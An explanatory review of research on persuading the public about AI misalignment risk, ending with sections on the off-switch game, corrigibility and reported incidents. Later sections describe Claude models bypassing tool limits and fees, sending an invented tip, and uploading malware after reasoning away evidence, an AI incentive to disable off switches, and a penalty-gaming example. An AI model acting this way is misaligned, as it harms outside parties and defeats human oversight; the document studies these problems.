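Advocates have sometimes chosen introductory readings by asking people which ones they like. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading conferences, to go through eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

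The researchers most liked *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman ranked next. Bowman's essay argues that researchers who work on language should take more interest in AI safety. Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and the views of people who build AI. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

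But readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. A researcher could enjoy the posts, agree with them and still reject the misalignment argument. Carlsmith's talk argues for a disturbing conclusion, so people who reject that conclusion will tend to rate the talk lower however well Carlsmith explains it. Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text had changed the researchers' view of the risk, though Gates later agreed that this would be interesting to know. The text about music in the AI Impacts poll is an extreme case of the same problem, since people found it compelling even though it gave them no reason to worry.

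The pilot was also small, and Gates's name appeared throughout a survey that included Gates's own talk. The pilot is best read as history, because the complaint about missing evidence dates from a time when developers had recorded far less about how AI agents behave.

### What conversation might add

A conversation avoids the problem with Cantor's essay because people can say what they think and get an answer. Gates's interviews had no comparison group. Two studies from November 2026 included one, but they were about other subjects.

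Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI model restated the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the belief, responding to their reasons. In an experiment with 903 people, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Among those who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, it fell by 1.4 points.

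People who received a single message tailored to their reasons, with no chance to reply, became 11.8 points less confident. Costello and colleagues estimate that this was 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. A separate experiment with 1,290 people tested other features of the dialogue. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate. But when Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by an average of 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

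Generic text may change beliefs less than tailored text. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Participants who discussed their suspicions with an AI ended up with weaker conspiracy beliefs than those who read a fact sheet or chatted about something else. Together with the result for single messages, this suggests that answering a person's own reasons could matter more than the back-and-forth of a conversation.

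It is far from certain that misalignment would work the same way. A conspiracy theory usually concerns something that has already happened, so an AI can cite many facts against it, whereas the misalignment argument is partly a forecast. If facts are mainly what changes people's minds, they should help most with factual objections, such as the belief that companies can control exactly what their AI does, and least with someone who accepts the facts but doubts the forecast. Costello and colleagues also measured how far people gave up a strongly held belief, which is different from persuading them to take up a new worry.

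Economic policy may be the closer comparison. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied opinions on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They chose this topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it, which is probably also true of misalignment. One openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved people's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to a 21-point swing in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

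Velez and colleagues measured that shift straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of it lasted, though a side experiment gives some indication. People's attitudes were 0.168 standard deviations more positive after they discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original, which is close to what Alexander found for essays after a month.

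Other participants in the study spent eight weeks using a chatbot that slipped in arguments about basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, mainly because the topic so rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added suggested questions and economic news to the home page, 40% of these participants never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. An argument that works well in conversation will not reach newcomers who never think to ask about it, and the polls suggest that few think to ask.

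The study also gives a reason not to treat persuasion as evidence that an argument is sound. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, and it moved supporters of a basic income towards opposing it (0.42 standard deviations) and opponents towards supporting it (0.22). A persuasive chatbot could presumably talk some people into the misalignment argument and others out of it.

### No randomised dialogue about AI risk

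No one appears to have published a randomised study of dialogue about AI risk. The closest is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models. A quarter discussed travel, as a control, and the rest discussed policy proposals. Just over half of the 65 proposals concerned AI chatbots, but these covered questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and which sources they should use.

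On those questions, 43.8% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts movement in either direction, so it includes some of the aimless drift that AI Impacts saw with sliders. Hewitt and colleagues encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not instruct the models to persuade. The result shows that people will reconsider opinions about AI while talking to one, but not whether they would accept any premise of the misalignment argument.

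*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* presents a chatbot, built by campaigners, that asks visitors why they doubt that AI will kill everyone and answers the objection they type in. Visitors can then rate how far it changed their minds. The ratings are hard to use because there is no control group, some of the lowest scores came from people who already agreed, and, as the chatbot's maker concedes, the people who leave a rating may not be typical. A critic found that the chatbot had made up a statistic and a quotation, with links that didn't work. The maker replied that this was very rare and that most conversations dealt with the arguments themselves. Still, a newcomer who noticed one made-up figure would have good reason to distrust the chatbot's other claims.

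### The missing study

A study of beginners could borrow most of its design from the work on conspiracy beliefs. Students in a first programming course would write down, in their own words, why they do or don't expect AI to pursue unintended goals with disastrous results. They would rate each of the five premises and type in a probability for the conclusion. The researchers would then assign each student at random to read one of four texts of similar length:

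- a reply to the student's own objection
- a general introduction to the misalignment argument
- an equally careful case against the argument, also tailored to what the student wrote
- a reply to the student's opinion on some unrelated subject, as a control

Single messages would be enough to begin with, since they kept most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs. A person could also check every reply for invented facts before a student saw it, which is impossible in a live conversation.

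Students would answer the same questions immediately afterwards and again a few months later. The later survey should open with a question that does not mention AI. A commenter on the chatbot's announcement described a suitable one, in which people list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The commenter recalled that in earlier surveys, about 30% to 65% of people added AI to their list or moved it up after an article or video about it. Someone who has just read about AI is almost bound to think of it, so the answer would be more informative after a few months.

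The study would need to be fairly large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual threshold for significance. Detecting an effect as large as the basic-income conversation's (*d* = 0.36) would take about 120 students per group, and detecting one half that size would take about 500. By the same rule, Field's reading test, with about 22 experts per passage, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. More than a third of Alexander's readers did not return for the second survey, so the groups would have to start larger to allow for similar dropout.

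The students' second set of written reasons might be the most useful result. Some students might drop their objection after reading the reply and raise their estimate of the danger, which would support the knowledge-deficit explanation, especially if the increase lasted. Others might accept the reply but keep their estimate and write down a new objection, which would suggest that the original one was never the reason for their doubt. If the tailored case against the argument lowered estimates as much as the case for it raised them, the experiment would have measured how easily beginners can be persuaded about AI in general.

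## Experiments on framing, messengers and real incidents

People can learn about the same risk from a frightening article, headlines, a chief executive's warning or an account of something an AI system has already done, and researchers have compared several of these. A frightening article raised people's sense of danger the most, even though they found it less credible, and messages about extinction were least effective at making people want to act. In focus groups in August 2026, a real incident made catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives as well as liberals, which warnings from company leaders had not done. But politics students who heard about the same incident that summer dismissed it as unimportant.

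### Fear, hope and vivid stories

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or lost control of them. The first covered only the risks. The second was hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce those risks. The third moved from fear to hope.

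The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), 9% of the frightening article's readers gave existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were equal in size, the 9% is about 27 people out of 300. People found this article less credible than the others, and Roniger's analysis suggests it would have raised perceived risk further if they had believed it more.

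Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for this. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Those readers also had more faith that regulation would work, which may explain part of the article's effect. The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause on some AI development. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's stated intention to read or talk about the risks.

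A reader of the results pointed out that, with only one article for each tone, something other than emotion could have caused these differences. The hopeful article, for instance, also gave people information about ways to reduce the risk. Roniger finds it hard to base firm recommendations on the study alone, and suggests testing different ways to explain misalignment, such as analogies, technical explanations and sample scenarios. Because every article covered both misuse and misalignment, some readers may have become more worried about terrorists but not about an AI with the wrong objective.

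An older study found a larger shift but had no control group. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read a news article or watched a video, then estimated it again. The average estimate rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, compared with about 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll, which used single short arguments.

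Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. After the article or video, 26% to 64% of people, depending on the group, added AI to their list or moved it up, with an average of 40%. Some may have done so only because they had just been reading or hearing about AI. Videos raised awareness more than articles did, but it is hard to tell why any particular item worked. One reader of the results thought a CNN clip succeeded because Stephen Hawking appeared in it, another credited a different speaker's delivery, and a third thought longer items did better.

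These results are now mainly of historical interest. The Observatory itself measured public awareness of the risk at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by mid-year, so many participants were probably hearing the idea for the first time. In September 2026, most Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about the risk, so researchers would by then have had more trouble finding people new to it.

Vividness can also increase concern. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories with statistics. People rated the victim stories as more vivid, and the difference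 in vividness statistically accounted for their extra effect.

The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story, and the others came from news reports, so an example does not have to be real to worry people. But readers frightened by this story learn about misuse, not misalignment. One commenter on the study similarly complained that raising concern is a poor aim unless people also understand something true.

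### Believing a risk and acting on it

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

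Jobs ranked first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages against each other and does not measure how effective any of them is. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling", so the two counts are equal across the 18 messages, and some theme has to come last even if all of them would have persuaded people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist that left a user unsure what was real did badly enough to lower the average for mental health.

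A British trial produced a similar result for extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes how Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, measured the willingness of 3,467 adults to act on various harms after reading about them. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. Job losses scored 58, although they had topped the American test, which did not include the environment. The study also measured action, and more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

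A message can fail to mobilise people who believe it. Someone may be convinced that AI could end humanity but see no point in a petition, because they expect governments to ignore it or cannot picture what a law would do. The voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely but did not put AI among their most important issues may have been in this position. A person who finds the misalignment argument absurd might still sign the same petition because it would also protect children. Social Change Lab planned its research around this difference between belief and action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign.

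Even people who choose a message about jobs may not act on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. The researchers even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. But they acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects, with no direct experimental evidence about AI.

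Roniger's results count against the strongest version of the first explanation, in which reminders of death make most people dismiss the danger, because the frightening article raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one did. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which fits a milder version in which people become both more worried and more defensive. The explanations also assume that the message is sound and that something about the audience keeps people from accepting it. But some of the people who explained their disagreement to Rethink Priorities gave reasons, good or bad, unrelated to fear of death.

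### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* is a prominent statement of the Distraction Argument. It calls wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat. One version of the argument, that people who hear about catastrophe become less concerned about present harms, is easy to test.

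Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

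Headlines about catastrophe modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this wording mixed up different judgements. A person could give a higher rating after concluding that AI could cause a catastrophe, while still doubting that it would.

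The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the idea of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some striking results were likely by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of statistical significance. It also disappeared in the larger third experiment. Of the increases, only the one of 0.18 remained significant after the same correction. So the headlines probably had little effect on concern about immediate harms.

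Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. That is strange if they took "existential" literally, since extinction would be far worse than biased decisions or misinformation. Perhaps they rated anything serious near the top of the scale, or were thinking of something milder than extinction.

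These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about deepfakes, though years of coverage might have effects that five headlines do not. They provide much less evidence about the rest of the charge, because people can rate every risk as serious, while newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study those by tracking grants or parliamentary time. Hoes was also cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

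dvd's politics students, some of whom made the same charge, had themselves heard plenty about catastrophe and were still very worried about jobs.

### Who gives the warning

dvd's students were not alone in suspecting the motives of company leaders. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), a former technology executive, Steve Dowling, attributes the leaders' dire predictions to a mixture of fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and probably some ego. Others interpret the same warnings as honest. A listener has no easy way to tell, because a leader who believed the warnings and one who wanted publicity could say exactly the same thing.

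*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a national panel from 2023 to 2025, finds that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason is a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. That belief could make people distrust researchers who warn about AI, or make the warnings easier to believe. Views of AI scientists were also less tied to politics than views of the other two groups.

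The messenger may matter less when the possible messengers have little to gain. Abel Brodeur and colleagues varied the framing of a message about AI's effect on the environment, and whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. The framing changed people's views on regulation and subsidies, but the messenger made very little difference. Neither messenger ran an AI company, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to someone who does.

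### A real incident in focus groups and in class

Engagious, a message-testing firm, tested warnings from company leaders and then replaced them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it moment by moment.

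The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Most people in the groups had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

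The evidence for this finding is weak. Engagious does not give the number of participants, any dial scores or a client's name. It did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other, and more news about the incident had come out between the two rounds. The August script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made people less inclined to object. Respondents went on to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which people had responded to poorly in July, with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

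The script also mixed misalignment with other dangers. Its future dangers included people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans "all-by-itself". Some of those who came to find catastrophe plausible may have been thinking of the first two, especially as the story involved hacking, which criminals already do.

The July groups supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a person can support requiring companies to be able to switch off their AI in a crisis without believing that a crisis is likely. Roniger noticed a similar gap between concern and policy support among Republicans, who perceived more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it.

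dvd's summer students had been unimpressed by the same incident, but the two audiences differed in several ways:

| | Engagious's August groups | dvd's summer students |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Conservative and liberal men and women, mostly new to the story | Politics students on a course that covered AI and its risks |
| Telling | A script designed to win support for AI safeguards | An instructor's account, open to argument |
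| Emphasis | The model's escape, its attacks on others and its deception | An attack that began in a hacking test |
| Reaction | Many were horrified | The model had followed its instructions |

Engagious expected to gain credibility by starting with problems people already cared about, such as jobs and harm to children, before introducing catastrophe. That cannot be enough on its own. The July script did not make a plausible case for catastrophic risk to conservatives, and the students already had fears about jobs, yet the incident did not alarm them.

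The emphasis on deception may have mattered more. People who believe that AI only does what it is told can easily explain a model that hacks during a hacking test, but a model that deceives people seems to have its own aims. A determined student could reply that deception is part of hacking. The instructor's students could also make such replies easily because they could question the story and hear each other's doubts, while the focus groups were reacting to a script as it played.

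The reactions may not conflict, since a person can be horrified by what a model did and also think it was following orders. Engagious reports how people felt about the incident but not why they thought the model had behaved as it did. Some might have given the students' answer if asked.

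## The objections "add a constraint" and "turn it off"

Engineers routinely restrict what dangerous machines can do. A lift won't move while its doors are open, a bank's software blocks transfers above the customer's limit, and a factory robot has a red button that cuts its power. These safeguards work without anyone having to settle what the machine "wants". So when someone warns that an AI might do terrible things in pursuit of its objective, an engineer can reasonably answer that we should block those actions and switch the AI off if it tries them anyway. More than a third of the experts in Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

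AI companies already build in limits like these. Willison (2025) describes a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models open web pages. A malicious page can contain hidden instructions, and a model that followed them could leak private data by opening a web address with the data written into it. The tool therefore opens only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned. Even if the hidden instructions fool the model completely, it cannot open an address it made up. This protection does not depend on the model's good judgement, though Anthropic warned that some risk remained.

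### Three kinds of constraint

"Add a constraint" can mean at least three things, which fail in different ways. The owner of the CEO AI in Gates's interviews could use any of them:

- A penalty inside the objective. The owner subtracts points from the AI's score for each bad result, and the AI still picks whatever gives the highest total.
- A learned rule of conduct. Developers train the AI on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and hope that it will behave acceptably in situations the examples did not cover.
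- An outside limit. The company's bank refuses any payment above $10,000 without a human signature, whatever the AI's objective or training.

An off switch can also take any of these forms. The owner can award the AI points for shutting down on request, developers can train it to comply, or an electrician can install a switch that cuts the power.

A student who has just learned to write an "if" statement may picture something simpler, a line of code that checks for harm and stops the program. Programmers can write that line when the harm is easy to detect, such as a payment above $10,000, and it limits the AI from outside. For a harm as vague as "exploiting people", they can't write such a check, so developers have to rely on examples and whatever the AI learns from them.

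### A penalty that rewards hiding complaints

Suppose the CEO AI can run the business in two ways. Option A earns 100 and leads to 5 recorded complaints. Option B removes the complaint form from the website, which puts off a few customers, so it earns 95 and records no complaints. If only profit counts, the AI chooses A and keeps the form.

The owner dislikes complaints and adds a penalty of *p* for each one. Option A is now worth 100 − 5*p*, while B is still worth 95, so B is worth more when *p* is greater than 1. The AI had no reason to touch the form before the owner added the penalty, so the constraint created the reason to hide complaints.

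The owner presumably wanted a third option, C, which fixes whatever people are complaining about. Suppose C costs 10, so it earns 90 and also leads to no recorded complaints.

| Penalty per complaint | A: change nothing | B: remove the form | C: fix the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 90 |

Raising the penalty only makes A worse. B still beats C at every penalty level, because a customer who has nowhere to complain scores the same as a satisfied one.

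The obvious repair is to penalise removing the form as well. A penalty of 20 would bring B down to 75, and C would then score highest as long as the penalty for each complaint was more than 2. That would stop this trick, but the AI could also move the form to a page that nobody finds, or offer refunds only to customers who withdraw their complaints, and the owner would have to think of each trick in advance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces misalignment in artificial agents to this difficulty, since nobody can specify in advance a reward that encourages the right behaviour in every situation. The paper compares it to the economic theory of contracts, in which an employer cannot write down everything an employee should do.

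The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, since companies manage well enough with incomplete contracts. Employees usually know what the employer meant, fear the law and can think of only so many clever tricks. An AI that could choose only between A, B and C would be safe after one fix, but the more options a system can consider, the more its owner has to anticipate.

Having an independent company survey the customers would be a better repair, because the AI would find it much harder to improve its score without improving the service. But this helps only if something other than the penalty stops the AI from influencing the survey. The neuroscientist who suggested replacing profit with people's happiness would face the same difficulty, because the AI would need some measure of happiness and might find a way to raise that measure without making anyone happier.

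### The off-switch game

An off switch is meant to let the owner stop the machine on seeing a trick, without having to predict every trick beforehand. But if premise 3 is right, a machine that is certain of its objective usually has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what kind of machine would leave the switch alone.

The game has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

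Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its three choices then have these average values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The human's decision gives this robot useful information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never the worse choice. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is highly confident.

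"The Off-Switch Game" defines the robot's incentive to wait as Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}. Here *U* is the value of the action to the human, π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the best alternative. In the example, Δ = 6 − 0 = 6.

Real people make mistakes, and a confident robot has less to learn from them. Suppose the robot is now 95% sure that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot waits, the human allows a good action 80% of the time, which adds 7.6, and wrongly allows a bad one 20% of the time, which subtracts 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth 7.4, so the robot overrides the human.

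| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 3.2 | Wait |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 7.4 | Act |

With these payoffs, overriding is worthwhile only when the robot is confident and the human is unreliable. At 95% confidence, the robot waits only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

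The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly stops a +10 action 20% of the time would wrongly allow a −20 action only about 6% of the time. That raises the value of waiting from 7.4 to about 7.5, which is still less than 8.5.

Overriding the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. In the last row of the table, the human also does better on average when overruled, if the robot's 95% confidence is justified. If the true probability is only 60%, however, acting leaves the human 2 worse off on average, while waiting for the same unreliable human would have gained 3.2. People most need the switch to work when the robot's confidence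 is misplaced, but the robot can't detect this and makes the same calculation either way.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. That loss would hurt every sale for a company selling such robots, but the company would benefit from the extra doubt only on the rare occasions when the robot would otherwise have been confidently wrong.

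### What the game assumes

The result assumes that the game consists of a single decision, that the human knows at least roughly whether the action is good, that the robot aims at the human's benefit, and that its beliefs about what the human might want are accurate. The robot also has to treat the human's decision as evidence. If it treated being switched off as a random event, it would never have a reason to prefer waiting.

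Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act.

Some criticism concerns how the game represents people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original formulas for the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes unrealistic, and derives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and colleagues that extends the toddler example. When people are imperfectly rational, a machine that infers what they really prefer can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally.

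The human in the original game also knows what the robot is proposing, whereas the CEO AI's owner has only the one-page memo. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a human with incomplete information. The machine has less reason to defer to a human who knows less than it does, and simple attempts to fix this can backfire. This seems a serious problem for the "turn it off" objection, because people are likely to know less than a highly capable AI about the work they have given it.

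All of these results describe ideal machines that calculate the value of each choice. Today's AI agents have no explicit table of payoffs, so we can't use the game to predict whether a particular agent would resist shutdown. The game is most useful for showing that whether a machine would let us turn it off depends on its design.

### A mistake in the machine's values

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined the assumption that the machine's picture of human values is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based their game on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine tries to benefit a person while learning from that person what counts as a benefit.

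In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and advises the machine. But there is a 10% chance that the machine's values contain a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so that it scores the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the human loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, which is too little to make up for this loss, so the human would do better not to use the machine.

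Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. The machine's uncertainty about which situation it is in doesn't help either, because it still treats the faulty formula as correct.

A hard-coded switch, which the machine must obey, does help. The human can recommend the safe action and press the switch if the machine chooses the risky one. The payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works properly and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.9. The engineer who says "turn it off" probably has this kind of switch in mind, and in Carey's model it is clearly better than trusting the machine to defer.

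An off switch stops working if the machine finds a way to avoid the situation in which the human can press it. Carey considers two changes to the machine's rewards that might prevent this. One is a large reward for shutting down, but then even a machine that works properly shuts down and does nothing useful. The other is a reward equal to what the machine would have expected to get by carrying on, so that both options give it the same expected reward. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain, for instance because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

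Carey points out that people need a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. Carey would rather have shutdown rely on one small part that engineers can verify, which is close to what the objectors want. The disagreement is over whether engineers could keep a highly capable machine from getting around that part.

### What Claude did when it met a restriction

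Developers now rely heavily on learned rules, and companies have begun to publish cases in which those rules failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes things that Claude models did on real websites without anyone intending it. In most of the recorded cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories:

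- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting past a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that in one case Claude searched a state agency's database without paying the fee, and in another it sent a police department an invented tip. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In the cases involving the fetching tool, Claude got around the same general kind of limit that Willison described.

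The finding does not show how often Claude gets around restrictions. Rijo notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. A collection of unintended actions will contain many workarounds, because when Claude meets a restriction and stops, there is probably no unintended action to record. Claude may have stopped properly thousands of times for each case in the report.

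Still, the cases count against the idea that a model will treat any barrier as a reason to stop. Getting around the fee helped Claude with its task, much as removing the form helped the CEO AI in the penalty example, even though nobody had given Claude the goal of avoiding fees. A sceptic could fairly say that some of these cases look like ordinary bugs, but an ordinary bug is enough for the argument if the system is capable enough to do great harm.

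### When a model decides that the rule does not apply

In September, Anthropic had published a closer study of more serious incidents, in which four Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

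Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the test with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

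A rule against attacking real systems gives little protection if the model can reason its way to the conclusion that no real system is involved. People get around their own rules in a similar way. In the penalty example, the owner measured the wrong thing. Here the rule may have been sensible and the mistake made in judging when it applied, which a better rule would not necessarily fix.

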